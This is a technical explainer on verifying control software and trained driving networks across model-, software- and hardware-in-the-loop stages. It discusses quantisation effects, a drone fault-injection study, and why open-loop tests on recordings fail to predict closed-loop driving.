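The MIL test passes because the controller model uses ordinary decimal numbers with no such limit. The SIL test fails when the car approaches an obstacle at that speed. It would also fail if another part of the code interpreted the stored 2,000 as tenths of a metre per second, giving a speed of 200 m/s. PikeTec calls fixed-point scaling particularly error-prone in the step from model to code. Integration mistakes, such as passing the distance where a function expects the speed, show up in the same way.

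Now suppose the programmer stores the square in a 32-bit variable, which has enough room. On a desktop computer, C multiplies two 16-bit numbers using 32 bits, so the result is correct. On some small microcontrollers, C's ordinary integers have only 16 bits, and the product overflows before the program stores it. The same source code passes the desktop test but calculates 2 centimetres in the car. Testing on an accurate emulator or the real processor would expose the fault.

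Tests of a desktop build also miss properties of the product other than execution time. The product's processor may lack hardware for floating-point arithmetic, and the desktop has none of the product's drivers, the programs that operate its sensors and actuators. An emulator can include more of these details, but only as accurately as someone has modelled them. The timing faults that Mandrioli and colleagues planted affected some set-ups differently from others.

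### Measuring code coverage

A back-to-back test says nothing about code that never ran. Engineers therefore measure code coverage, the proportion of the code that a set of tests has exercised. Take a line that brakes if the camera sees an obstacle or the driver presses the pedal:

- Statement coverage requires the tests to execute each statement, so one test in which the car brakes is enough for the braking command.
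- Branch coverage requires each decision to go both ways, so it adds a test in which the car does not brake.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each condition can change the decision by itself. This takes three tests: neither condition true, only the obstacle, and only the pedal.

The third criterion would catch a fault that the other two might miss. *Multiple Analyses, Requirements Once* (2019), which describes a test generator for car software, notes that an "or" of two inputs is true for three input combinations. If the generator picks the combination in which both inputs are true, the test passes even when the code ignores the pedal input.

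If no test reaches a piece of code, either a test is missing or the software contains a function nobody asked for. Full coverage is a weaker finding, because executing a line does not show that it is right. The DUCO tests in the previous section exercised every decision and condition in the controller model but missed 16 of 89 planted faults.

### What the standards ask for

*ISO 26262* is the car industry's standard for preventing hazards from malfunctioning electronics. Developers assign each safety requirement an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least stringent, to D. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) goes through the 2011 edition clause by clause. Developers must show that each software unit complies with its design specification, and the standard lists five kinds of test for doing so: requirements-based tests, interface tests, fault injection,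 resource-use tests, and, "if applicable", a back-to-back comparison between model and code.

The standard grades such methods as "recommended" or "highly recommended" for each ASIL. According to Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, back-to-back testing is recommended for ASIL A and B and highly recommended for C and D. PikeTec's guide to its tool overstates this by saying that ISO 26262 requires back-to-back testing. The company's own page on the method correctly says only that the standard recommends it for ASIL C and D. The standard requires a team to demonstrate compliance with the design, and a back-to-back test is one listed way to do so, but a team that writes its code by hand from a text specification has no model to use in such a test.

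Developers must also measure coverage, and if it is too low, they must add tests or explain why the existing ones are sufficient. According to *Multiple Analyses, Requirements Once*, branch coverage is suitable for ASIL A to C, and the standard highly recommends MC/DC for ASIL D.

Another clause in the 2011 edition requires the test environment to resemble the target as closely as possible. Developers who test elsewhere must analyse the differences, including those in the compiled code, and use them to specify further tests on the target. They may therefore use desktop SIL testing, but they would have to identify differences such as the 16-bit arithmetic in the braking example and test them later on the target.

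In civil aviation, the main software standard is *DO-178C*, and *DO-331* adds rules for model-based development. RTCA, which publishes both, allows developers to use simulation as evidence for some objectives, such as showing that a design model meets its requirements. Developers must still meet the original objective through the simulation, and must also review the simulation's test cases, procedures and results (RTCA, 2020).

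Under these rules, developers cannot substitute simulation of the model for tests of the compiled program. Rapita Systems says that developers still have to test the executable code on the target hardware, and that coverage of the model does not replace coverage of the code. MathWorks' *Qualified Software Testing* describes how to measure code coverage in a SIL test on a desktop or on the target board. At the most demanding level, developers must also justify any differences that the compiler introduces between the source code and the executable, according to LDRA's *testing auto generated code for safety critical systems*. A desktop test cannot provide that justification because a desktop compiler produces a different executable from the one that will fly.

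### Converting a trained network

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* classes back-to-back testing as not applicable to machine-learning components. That seems too strict for a network that developers convert for the product. They don't write its code from a design model, but they can use the network in its training framework as the reference and check that the converted version makes the same decisions. Differences between the two versions can arise at four points.

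The first is the export, often to ONNX, a format that many programs can run. *AIPC* (2026), a paper on automating this work with AI agents, warns that a successful conversion does not guarantee that the converted network computes the same function as the original. It may output only zeros or invalid numbers, or read its inputs in the wrong order.

A quick check at loading time catches some of these errors. In *SAMpLE*, Albu and Vinco (2026) ran exported models inside a simulation of an embedded system. Before each simulation, their program checked that the model had the right number of inputs and produced a finite output for a trial input. This check would catch a missing input but not two inputs in the wrong order. They also compared the models' accuracy before and after export on two sets of electricity-use data. The largest change in R², a measure of fit that is 1 for perfect predictions,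 was 0.003. However, they tested linear models and collections of decision trees, not neural networks. R² also summarizes thousands of predictions in one number, so it can hide a few large changes.

The second point is *quantisation*, which replaces 32-bit floating-point numbers with smaller ones, often 8-bit integers, to save memory and time. A number *x* becomes an integer *q* such that

*x* ≈ *s*(*q* − *z*),

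where *s* is the step size and *z* is the integer that stands for zero. Eight bits allow 256 values. With a step of 0.05 and *z* = 0, they cover the range from −6.40 to 6.35, and anything outside it is cut to the nearest end. A smaller step gives more precision but a shorter range. To choose the steps for values inside the network, the conversion tool often runs a sample of inputs through it, a procedure called *calibration*.

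Quantisation can also bring back the scaling error from the braking example. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) describes one conversion with Google's LiteRT software that produces a network that outputs its scores as 8-bit codes. A program that reads these codes as ordinary numbers, without applying *s* and *z*, gets the wrong scores.

Third, the product's code may prepare camera images differently from the training code. It may resize or crop them with a different routine, or scale brightness from 0 to 255 when the network expects 0 to 1. Testers can locate such faults by comparing the model with the compiled software twice, once on the same prepared image, which tests only the conversion, and once on the same raw image, which also tests the preparation.

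The fourth is the accelerator, the chip that runs the network in the product. Accelerators differ in their routines for integer arithmetic, so the same file can give different results on different accelerators.

### When a small error changes the decision

Suppose a network gives "brake" a score of 2.31 and "continue" a score of 2.29, and the car does whatever scores higher. After quantisation, the scores are in steps of 0.05, so both become 2.30. Each score has changed by only 0.01, so a back-to-back test with a tolerance of 0.05 passes. But "brake" no longer scores higher than "continue". If the program chooses the first of two equal scores, as many do, the car's action depends on the order in which a programmer listed the options.

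Rounding the final scores can create a tie but cannot reverse their order, because the larger score never rounds to less than the smaller one does. Full quantisation also rounds the weights and the values inside the network, and those errors can move the two scores in opposite directions. If each score can change by up to *ε*, the decision is certain to stay the same only when the original gap is greater than 2*ε*. A tolerance of 0.05 therefore guarantees only decisions with a gap above 0.10. The gap in this example is 0.02, so the tolerance would have to be below 0.01.

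A small error in the scores can change which option ranks first, so the remedy is to compare the decisions as well as the scores. A network that outputs a steering angle doesn't rank options, so a small error only turns the wheel slightly more or less. But if later code compares that angle with a limit, a small error can still change which action the car takes.

### How often conversion changes decisions

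Rane converted four image classifiers and one sentiment classifier with four widely used tools. He ran the original and converted networks on 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences and counted the inputs on which their decisions differed. In 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit precision, no decision changed. One tool, Nvidia's TensorRT, uses a less precise mode by default, which changed nine decisions by one of the image classifiers.

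The 8-bit conversions were much less faithful. The table gives Rane's results for two of the image classifiers, with the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Conversion tool | ResNet-50: decisions changed | ResNet-50: accuracy | EfficientNet B0: decisions changed | EfficientNet B0: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 | 72.93% | −59.69 |
| TensorRT | 8.11% | −1.86 | 98.13% | −84.25 |
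| ExecuTorch | 2.48% | −0.48 | 16.97% | −9.33 |
| LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 | 17.44% | −9.60 |

Any accuracy check would reject the EfficientNet conversions. The ONNX Runtime version of ResNet-50 is harder to catch because about 320 decisions changed, but the net loss was only 12 correct answers in 7,854. The conversion corrected 102 of the original network's errors and introduced 114 new ones, and the other changes replaced one wrong answer with another. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* interprets ISO 26262 as requiring a careful assessment of each failure on the test set, which would mean examining all 114 new errors.

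The choice of calibration inputs mattered about as much as the conversion itself. Rane made two ONNX Runtime versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in which 256 images he used for calibration, and they classified 3.44% of the test images differently. A test result therefore applies only to the converted file the team tested, and the team has to repeat the comparison if it calibrates the network again.

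Hardware can also change a network's predictions. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran the same exported file on seven classes of hardware, including ordinary processors and accelerators for cars. With 32-bit numbers, every pair of hardware classes agreed on all 1,000 predictions. With 8-bit numbers, pairs that used the same integer routine still agreed on all 1,000, but the others agreed on only 958 to 965, again with no loss of accuracy. A SIL test of an 8-bit network on a desktop computer may therefore estimate its accuracy on the car's accelerator well but get individual decisions wrong.

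Neither study put a converted network in control of anything. A car that decides many times a second may recover from one changed decision before it matters, or the change may start a manoeuvre that later decisions continue. Developers have to run the converted network in the closed loop to find out which happens. Rane's preprint also covers only a few networks, and he ran the phone versions on desktop processors, which may round differently from phone processors.

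### Choosing inputs for the comparison

Coverage helps engineers decide which tests to add for ordinary code, but it is of little use for a network. The code that runs a network mostly repeats a few operations, multiplying inputs by weights, adding the results and applying a simple function, so processing a single image can execute nearly every statement. Replacing the weights with those of a badly trained network of the same shape would leave the coverage from that image unchanged, although the car might no longer brake.

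Coverage is still informative for the code around the network, such as the lines that reject an impossible steering angle. For the network itself, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* mentions proposed substitutes, including *neuron coverage*, which counts how many of the network's units the tests activate. It also describes injecting faults by randomly altering the weights. If the tests still pass after a harmful alteration, they would probably miss a similar error in the conversion.

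Rane proposes testing the decisions that the original network found hardest. Before converting anything, he selected the 200 of 2,000 training inputs with the smallest gap between the two highest probabilities. The check rejected a converted network if it changed any of those 200 decisions. It rejected all 46 converted versions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions on the full test set, and none of the 35 that changed no decisions. With a random set of 200 inputs, the check rejected 42 of the 46.

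The gap doesn't explain every changed decision. Before running the experiments, Rane predicted that the gap would identify the vulnerable inputs for every 8-bit image conversion. The prediction held for ResNet-50 and another network, but failed for the two networks that lost much of their accuracy, because they also changed decisions that the originals had made confidently. The 200 inputs still exposed those conversions, since a badly damaged network fails on both easy and hard images. The set is small enough to run on the product's own accelerator after every conversion, which would also reveal the hardware differences that Shin measured.

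## Which faults each stage reveals

When a control system misbehaves, running the same test at another stage can help engineers find the cause. For the oscillating motor in the first section, they would run the code without the hardware. If the motor still oscillates, they can safely blame the code only if the substitute for the hardware works properly. An emulator that runs the code at the wrong moments can cause a failure that the finished product would not have. This happened twice when Mandrioli and colleagues compared the stages on a drone.

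### The drone experiment

The Crazyflie is a small drone made by Bitcraze, which publishes the drone's software and hardware design. A motion sensor measures the drone's acceleration and rotation, a laser measures its height, and a camera tracks how the ground moves beneath it. A Kalman filter, a standard method of combining noisy measurements, uses these readings to estimate the drone's position and speed. PID controllers then set the motor voltages.

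Mandrioli and colleagues planted ten faults in the flight software, one at a time. Two were real bugs that Bitcraze's engineers suggested because they had struggled to reproduce and identify them. The researchers based the other eight on kinds of fault that robot developers had reported in two earlier surveys. Each fault changed between one and 37 lines of code.

They tested the ten faulty versions and the unaltered software in SIL, HIL and real flight, which made 33 tests. They left MIL out of the comparison because it does not run the flight software, and they could recreate only four of the ten faults in the controller model. SIL and HIL used the same plant model, so any difference between them came from how the software ran. It ran on an emulator in SIL and on the drone's own processor in HIL, where the processor paused every millisecond while a computer simulated the physics and wrote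 new sensor readings into its memory.

Each flight lasted 10 seconds. The drone rose to 0.5 metres, moved 0.2 metres along one horizontal axis, then returned along that axis while moving 0.2 metres along the other. The researchers kept the movements small because the camera and laser become less accurate at greater heights and over larger movements, so sensor noise alone might make a flight fail. According to the 2025 replication report by Mandrioli and colleagues, simulating one such flight took up to 12 hours in SIL and less than a couple of hours in HIL.

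They scored each flight by its integrated squared error:

score = the sum over time of |*r*(*t*) − *p*(*t*)|²

Here *r* is the commanded position and *p* is the actual position, so a higher score is worse. The real flights had no external measurement of position, so *p* was the drone's own estimate.

To see how much real flights vary, the researchers flew the unaltered software 30 times. Four flights crashed immediately for no apparent reason, perhaps because moving parts in the motion sensor had stuck. Across the other 26, the estimated position at any given moment varied by up to 10 centimetres. The researchers therefore counted a real flight as impaired only if its score was more than 20 points above normal. SIL and HIL tests give the same result every time, so for those they allowed a difference of only a few points.

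### The results

In the table, "yes" means that the fault impaired the flight. The scores are in brackets.

| Fault | SIL | HIL | Real flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered software) | No (134) | No (135) | No (202) |
| Motor command rounded to zero | Yes (2,813) | Yes (2,813) | Yes (2,488) |
| Wrong starting position | Yes (1,856) | Yes (1,869) | Yes (1,400) |
| Inconsistent rotation data | Yes (4,758) | Yes (4,130) | Yes (3,954) |
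| Values overwritten during a calculation | No (134) | No (134) | No (214) |
| Motor command read in the wrong format | Yes (157) | Yes (192) | No (218) |
| Accelerometer bytes swapped | Yes (2,841) | No (134) | Yes (210,345) |
| Gyroscope axes swapped | Yes (13,464) | No (134) | Yes (272,562) |
| Estimator run by a sleep timer | Yes (172,849) | No (139) | No (200) |
| Camera interval measured by another timer | Yes (131,575) | No (136) | No (202) |
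| Slow system clock | No (133) | No (135) | Yes (245) |

Eight faults impaired the flight in software-in-the-loop testing, four in hardware-in-the-loop testing and six in real flight. The researchers chose the faults to cover different categories, not to match how often each kind occurs, so these counts are not detection rates.

Compared with the real flights, SIL produced three false failures, in which the run failed in simulation but the physical system succeeded, and one false pass, which is the reverse. HIL produced one false failure and three false passes.

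### Faults in the control calculations

Three faults in the control calculations impaired the flight at every stage. The first rounded motor commands between 0 and 1 down to 0, so the drone never took off. The second set the initial position estimate to 1.5 metres instead of 0. The drone had no sensor for its absolute horizontal position, so the estimator could not correct the error, and the controller flew the drone to the wrong place. The third made the rotation data inconsistent. The camera's image of the ground shifts both when the drone travels and when it tilts, so the estimator has to subtract the effect of rotation to estimate speed. With inconsistent data, it got the speed wrong, and the drone swung back and forth.

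All three stages run this code, and the effects of the faults don't depend on fine details of the physics. The plant model treated the drone as rigid and left out turbulence near the ground. It was still accurate enough to reveal these faults, although the simulated oscillations were slightly slower than those in the real flight.

One calculation in the drone's estimator should use the old values throughout, but the faulty code overwrote some of them partway through. The control loop tolerated the error, so it didn't impair any flight. However, the code no longer implemented the equations its designers had chosen, so guarantees from control theory no longer applied. Mandrioli and colleagues warn that the drone might perform worse in wind. The open-loop comparison from the previous section is more likely to expose such a fault than another calm flight.

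### Code that a stage skips

The swapped bytes and swapped axes are faults in the low-level code that reads the motion sensor. Swapping the two bytes of a 16-bit reading can turn 1 into 256, and swapping the gyroscope's axes makes a forward tilt register as a sideways one. The SIL emulator imitated the motion sensor itself, so the software ran the faulty code and the simulated drone crashed. In HIL, the computer supplied finished readings at a later point in the software, so the faulty code never ran and the flight was normal.

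Skipping code can also cause a false failure. In the motor-format fault, one part of the software stored the motor command as a fraction and another read it as a whole number. The real drone was unaffected because its software checked the motor hardware to tell whether it was flying. SIL and HIL did not drive any motors, so the software used the faulty stored value instead, and the wrong answer disturbed the position estimate. Mandrioli and colleagues accept that this result can be read either as a false failure or as the discovery of dead code, a value that the product calculates but never uses. An engineer would probably want to know about it, since a later version of the software might start using it.

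### Clocks that disagree

Two changes to the software's timing impaired the flight only in SIL. One used a sleep timer to run the estimator after a fixed wait, instead of whenever the motion sensor signals that it has new data. This is poor practice because the actual intervals vary slightly. The other used a different timer to measure the interval between camera readings. The estimator needs that interval to turn a movement into a speed, so the speed is wrong if the timers disagree.

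Both versions flew normally on the drone's own processor. Mandrioli and colleagues note that changing the timer is not strictly a fault as long as the timers agree. The emulator distorted time, so parts of the software fell out of sync. Profiling the real processor might make the emulator more accurate, but the researchers describe accurate emulation of execution time as an open research problem.

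The slow clock, by contrast, made the real flight visibly worse but not the simulated ones. The drone's operating system should count 1,000 ticks a second, but the researchers set it to 800. In SIL and HIL, the plant model advanced in step with those ticks, so the simulated drone slowed down along with its software and the flight looked normal. The real drone's motion didn't slow down, so with ticks 1.25 milliseconds apart instead of 1, the controller reacted late.

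### Do the stages form a hierarchy?

The usual view is that each stage adds realism to the one before, and Valle and colleagues describe MIL, SIL and HIL as levels of increasing fidelity. *An Empirical Evaluation of White-box and Black-box Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (2025) describes HIL as the level where engineers combine the software with the real control unit, including its drivers and real-time operating system. If each stage only added realism, HIL should reveal every real fault that SIL reveals, as well as others.

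In the drone experiment, HIL revealed four faults that impaired the flight. SIL revealed the same four and four others, two of them serious enough to crash the real drone. Mandrioli and colleagues conclude that there is no strict hierarchy, and that the faults found in one set-up are neither a subset nor a superset of those found in another. Their results don't quite support the second claim, because SIL found every fault that HIL did, but they do contradict the usual ranking of HIL above SIL. HIL's advantage was that it correctly passed the two timing changes that SIL failed.

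These results may not apply to HIL in general, because the researchers used the drone's ordinary hardware and a debugging cable, a set-up closer to what MathWorks calls PIL. They acknowledge that dedicated hardware could send signals through the drone's input connections, which would run the skipped sensor code, and could read the motor commands directly. A plant model running in real time would also have revealed the slow clock. If these improvements worked as intended, HIL would have agreed with real flight on all ten faults. The experiment therefore shows that a later stage does not necessarily reveal more faults, but it does not show that a well-equipped HIL rig would miss faults that SIL finds.

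SIL's good coverage of the sensor code also depended on how the SIL was built. Mohr (2025) points out in *Modular Full-System Simulation for Cyber-Physical Systems* that the SIL simulator supplied with ArduPilot, a widely used autopilot program, replaces most of the hardware-specific code with its own. A fault in the driver for a particular motion sensor can't appear there, so that kind of SIL would probably have missed the swapped bytes and axes too.

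Studies of real bugs don't settle which stage is better either. *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (Timperley, Afzal and colleagues, 2018) examined 228 bug fixes in ArduPilot. Only ten of the bugs needed specific physical hardware, though the researchers had expected most to be hard to reproduce in simulation. Their sample covered only the modules that control particular kinds of vehicle, not the shared libraries, so it provides little evidence about sensor drivers. *Avis* (2021) counted reported bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, another autopilot program. Sensor bugs made up 20% of the total but 40% of those that caused a crash. This category includes the handling of failed sensors as well as driver faults, but the result suggests that a test that skips sensor code can miss some of the most dangerous bugs.

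Hardware tests often find defects in memory use, running time and scheduling that simulation misses, according to *Event-Driven Simulation for Rapid Iterative Development of Distributed Space Flight Software* (2025). But the same paper describes a hardware testbed that could represent only one spacecraft at a time, so the team could not use it to test how several spacecraft navigate together. Test set-ups are hard to rank by realism alone because one can be more realistic in some respects and less so in others.

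### Choosing stages that differ

Mandrioli and colleagues recommend that engineers make the stages as different as possible in what they leave out, instead of making each one as realistic as possible. They argue mainly that these differences help engineers find the cause of a failure. The inconsistent rotation data impaired the flight at every stage, so an engineer can rule out any component that at least one stage had replaced, such as the sensor hardware. The swapped bytes caused a crash in SIL but not in HIL, which suggests a fault in the code that HIL skips. If HIL ran that code too, it would also fail, and the engineer would lose this clue.

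SIL failed and HIL passed in all four cases, including the two timing changes, so this pattern alone does not identify the fault. Only the real flight showed whether the software or the emulator was responsible. Checking whether the readings that reach the estimator match those the simulator sent would be safer than flying a drone that has just crashed in simulation, and it would reveal swapped axes immediately.

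Leaving a gap in HIL to make diagnosis easier is also risky. If the team's SIL set-up skips the sensor code too, a fault in that code will first appear in flight, where it could cause a crash. Running each part of the software at some stage before the physical test should therefore take priority over making the stages different.

The slow-clock fault better supports the recommendation. Neither SIL nor HIL testing revealed it, because both used a plant model that waits for the software. If either set-up had kept time independently, it could have revealed the fault. A team can look for such gaps by listing what each set-up leaves out and checking which items appear on every list.

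Mohr's proposal would fill this gap. It connects separate simulators for the physics and the computer and keeps them on a common simulated time, which doesn't depend on the ticks the flight software counts. A slow tick should then disturb the simulated flight as it does the real one, but results for subtler timing faults would still depend on how accurately the simulated processor runs the code.

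### How far the drone results apply

Mandrioli and colleagues tested one drone on one flight path. They flew each faulty version once, repeating a flight only when the drone crashed immediately, to check that a stuck sensor was not the cause. They argue that this matters little because the differences between stages come from how each set-up works. That is convincing for the swapped bytes, since HIL never ran the affected lines and so could not have revealed the fault on any flight path. It is less convincing for the overwritten values, which they tested only in one short flight without wind.

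The slow clock is the only fault revealed only by real flights, and its score of 245, against a limit of 222, comes from a single flight. The mechanism makes the result plausible, but a few repeats would have made it more certain. The real flights are also an imperfect standard because the researchers calculated their scores from the drone's own position estimate. When that estimate starts 1.5 metres off, the drone can register reaching its target while hovering somewhere else. This error was large enough to show anyway, but a small one could go unnoticed.

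Other products may react differently to the same faults. A light drone responds quickly, so its software has to run on time, whereas a slower system might tolerate a late command. An aircraft usually has redundant sensors, so the readings from a sensor with swapped axes might conflict with the others before the fault caused a crash.

The Crazyflie's controller was also a conventional one. With a neural network in its place, a HIL test could still skip code and a plant model could still wait for a slow clock. If the software swaps the red and blue channels of a camera image, a HIL rig that gives the network correctly prepared images will hide the fault, just as the drone's HIL test hid the swapped axes. But the experiment can't show how a network would respond to a fault that reached it. The drone's feedback loop absorbed the overwritten values, and a trained network might do the same or might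 steer very differently after a small change in its inputs.

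## Testing a trained network on recorded data and in a closed loop

Developers usually start with an open-loop test, which runs a trained network on recordings that they kept out of its training data. For a network that steers a car, the recording is a video from a human-driven car, with the driver's steering angle for each image. The test program feeds the images to the network and measures how far its angles are from the driver's.

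When the network controls the car, each steering angle affects the next image. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that small steering errors leave a car pointing half a degree to the right of its lane at 20 m/s. It drifts 17 centimetres a second, and after 6 seconds it is more than a metre off centre. Its camera shows the road from a position competent drivers rarely occupy, so the training data contain few such images. The network may then steer worse, or it may steer back, as the drone's feedback loop compensated for one of the planted faults in the previous section. The recording can't show which will happen, because none of its images come from a car that has drifted.

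### How errors can compound

Training a network to copy an expert's actions is called *imitation learning*. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how badly such a network can do if it rarely disagrees with the expert on recorded data:

*J*(*π*) ≤ *J*(*π\**) + *T*²*ε*

- *π* is the learned policy and *π\** is the expert's.
- *T* is the number of decisions in the task.
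- *J* is the expected total cost over those decisions, each of which costs between 0 and 1.
- *ε* is the probability that the learned policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits.

An open-loop test estimates *ε*. If *T* is 100 and *ε* is 0.001, the extra cost can be as high as 100² × 0.001 = 10. If each error added at most 1 to the cost and had no later effect, the extra cost would be at most *Tε* = 0.1.

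*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) informally explains the square. Suppose the policy can never recover from an error. An error at the first decision then loses 100 steps, an error at the second loses 99, and so on. With an error probability of 0.001 at every decision, the expected number of lost steps is about 4.9. It reaches the full 10 if all the errors come at the start. For example, a policy that errs with probability 0.1 at the first decision and never afterwards loses all 100 steps one time in ten. An open-loop test would give both policies the same score because both have an average error rate of 0.001.

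The bound is a worst case, and the extra cost is lower in many tasks. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers tasks in which the expert could take over after any wrong action and limit the extra cost to *u*. The total extra cost is then at most *uTε*, which is 0.2 in the example if *u* is 2. Keeping a car in its lane is often a task of this kind, because a driver can usually recentre a car that has drifted a little. But *ε* in this formula is the error rate in the states that the learned policy reaches, and a recording of the expert doesn't contain those. To measure it, someone has to run the policy in a closed loop and ask the expert what to do in each state. DAgger, the training method introduced in the paper, adds those states and the expert's answers to the training data and trains the policy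 again.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that a suitable training objective can guarantee that the extra cost of learning from recordings alone grows at most linearly with *T*, rather than quadratically. The guarantee assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, that the policy uses one set of parameters throughout the task, and that the expert's policy is among those the training could produce. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot, the extra cost as a share of the total reward did not grow with *T*. But the guarantee concerns what a training method achieves with a given number of demonstrations, so a tester who knows only a finished network's error rate still can't rule out quadratic growth.

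### The steering-network studies

*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) measured how often the two kinds of test disagree. The researchers used Autumn and Chauffeur, two networks that turn camera images into steering angles, from a public competition run by the online-course company Udacity. They tested both in 50 randomly generated scenarios in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. They repeated the comparison with 90 scenarios and a third network, Komanda, in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021).

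For the open-loop test, the simulator produced a video of each drive and calculated the correct steering angle for each image from the shape of the road. A network passed if its average error was below 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the simulated car and passed if it stayed within about 1 metre of the lane's centre. Both tests used simulated images, so a difference in realism cannot explain why their results differed.

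| Study | Network | Scenarios | Failed closed-loop test | Of these, passed open-loop test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Autumn | 50 | 46 | 22 |
| 2019 | Chauffeur | 50 | 41 | 17 |
| 2021 | Autumn | 90 | 76 | 40 |
| 2021 | Chauffeur | 90 | 72 | 57 |
| 2021 | Komanda | 90 | 76 | 53 |

In one scenario that the open-loop test missed, the network's error was below 1 degree on every image, but the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the centre. The network failed the open-loop test but passed the closed-loop test in only two cases. Both were close to the limits, and Ul Haq and colleagues found that the cars would have drifted further on a longer road.

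In the 2021 study, networks that had passed the open-loop test failed in the closed loop only slightly less often than networks overall, in 77% of 194 runs compared with 83% of all 270. One reason is that the average error measures the size of steering errors but not their direction. A network that alternates between steering 2 degrees too far left and 2 degrees too far right may stay near the centre of the lane, while one that always steers 2 degrees too far right leaves it, yet both have an average error of 2 degrees.

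The researchers also tried to avoid some closed-loop runs, each of which took up to 20 or 30 minutes. They used a rule-learning program to look for conditions, such as the weather or the shape of the road, under which the two tests reliably agreed, so that engineers could rely on the open-loop result in those conditions. The best rule that predicted agreement was right only 71% of the time, so they concluded that open-loop results could not reduce the time needed for closed-loop testing. Still, 74 of the 76 open-loop failures in the 2021 study coincided with a closed-loop failure, which is a good reason to fix a network that fails in open loop before spending hours on simulation.

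These studies are now mainly of historical interest because the networks date from 2016 and only steer. Udacity's test video showed only sunny weather, whereas the scenarios included rain, snow and fog. This difference may partly explain why so many runs failed. The percentages also depend on the scenarios. For example, the open-loop test missed 41% of Chauffeur's closed-loop failures in 2019 and 79% in 2021.

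### Newer planners and the human driver's path

Many newer driving networks are *planners*, which output a path for the next few seconds instead of a single steering angle. The traditional open-loop measure for a planner is the average distance between its path and the human driver's. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published values of this error with scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. The score for each route is the percentage the planner completes, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle.

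The distance error did not predict the driving score. Of seven planners, UniAD had the smallest error but the second-lowest driving score, 37.7. Hydra-NeXt had the highest driving score, 65.9, with the fourth-smallest error. If a smaller error always went with better driving, the rank correlation would be −1. Wang and colleagues report −0.36, but the values they list for the seven planners give about −0.14. With so few planners, neither correlation is distinguishable from chance.

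One study found that a small network given only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or the traffic, matched the best planners on nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings. The network could do well because most of the driving in nuScenes is simple, and a car that is going straight will usually keep going straight.

Distance error is a more useful measure when the driving is more varied. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five planners on a benchmark that recreates a wider range of real traffic in simulation. The planner with the largest open-loop distance error, AD-MLP, also drove worst in the closed loop. VAD had the smallest error, but UniAD drove best, successfully completing 47% of its runs.

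Scoring a planner by its distance from the driver's path can also penalise good driving. If the driver overtook a parked van and the planner waits behind it for a gap, the two paths differ by many metres, yet both are safe. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists this among the reasons open-loop and closed-loop results disagree.

### Why engineers still use recordings

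Recordings contain real sensor data, including glare, dirt on the lens and objects that nobody would think to simulate. Closed-loop tests usually need simulated images, which a network may handle worse than real ones. Before their main comparison, Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated drives with similar stretches of Udacity's real video. For Autumn and Komanda, the average error on the simulated images differed from that on the real ones by more than 2.5 degrees in fewer than 5% of pairs. For Chauffeur, it differed by that much in about a third of pairs, and in all of those the error was larger on the simulated images. Some of Chauffeur's closed-loop failures may therefore have come from the simulator.

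Open-loop tests also run much faster, because a computer can process thousands of recordings in parallel, whereas a closed-loop simulation has to calculate each moment from the one before. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) note in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* that artists and engineers build most driving simulators by hand, which limits how realistic and varied the scenes are. Open-loop results are easy to repeat, but the same planner's score on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, can change by about 5 points between runs, according to Wang and colleagues, which is enough to reverse the order of two similar planners.

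This explains why researchers have tried to get more out of recordings instead of abandoning them, but it doesn't answer the objection that a recording covers only the path the expert took.

### Simulating a few seconds from a recording

*NAVSIM* (2024) keeps the real images but judges a plan by its consequences. The planner receives one set of real sensor readings and plans the next 4 seconds. A simulated car then follows that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The planner receives no new images during the 4 seconds, so the test is still open-loop, but it can show that a plan would hit something or leave the road. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) still uses this benchmark, which draws on about 120 hours of city driving. The score for each plan is

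score = *NC* × *DAC* × (5*TTC* + 2*C* + 5*EP*) / 12

Each quantity lies between 0 and 1. *NC* falls below 1 if the car causes a collision, and *DAC* is 0 if it leaves the drivable area. *TTC* is 0 if the car comes too close to a collision, *C* measures comfort, and *EP* measures progress along the route. A plan that leaves the drivable area scores 0 however good it is otherwise. A plan that makes 60% of the possible progress but is otherwise perfect scores 0.83.

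This score predicts closed-loop driving far better than distance from the human's path does. Among eight planners with published results on both benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between it and the Bench2Drive score. Progress was the best single predictor, at 0.83, and collision avoidance was a much weaker one, at 0.45. All eight planners scored at least 97.8% on collision avoidance, so that measure barely distinguished them.

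The main exception was SafeDrive. It had the best results of the eight planners for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, and it ranked third on the NAVSIM score but only fifth in the closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, since Bench2Drive penalizes slow driving. Their own data make this doubtful, because SafeDrive had the third-highest progress score, above two planners that beat it in the closed loop. Also, of the two Bench2Drive scoring methods they describe, the one used for these results leaves slow driving out of the driving score. SafeDrive may have become stuck in traffic that reacted to it, but its published scores aren't enough to confirm that.

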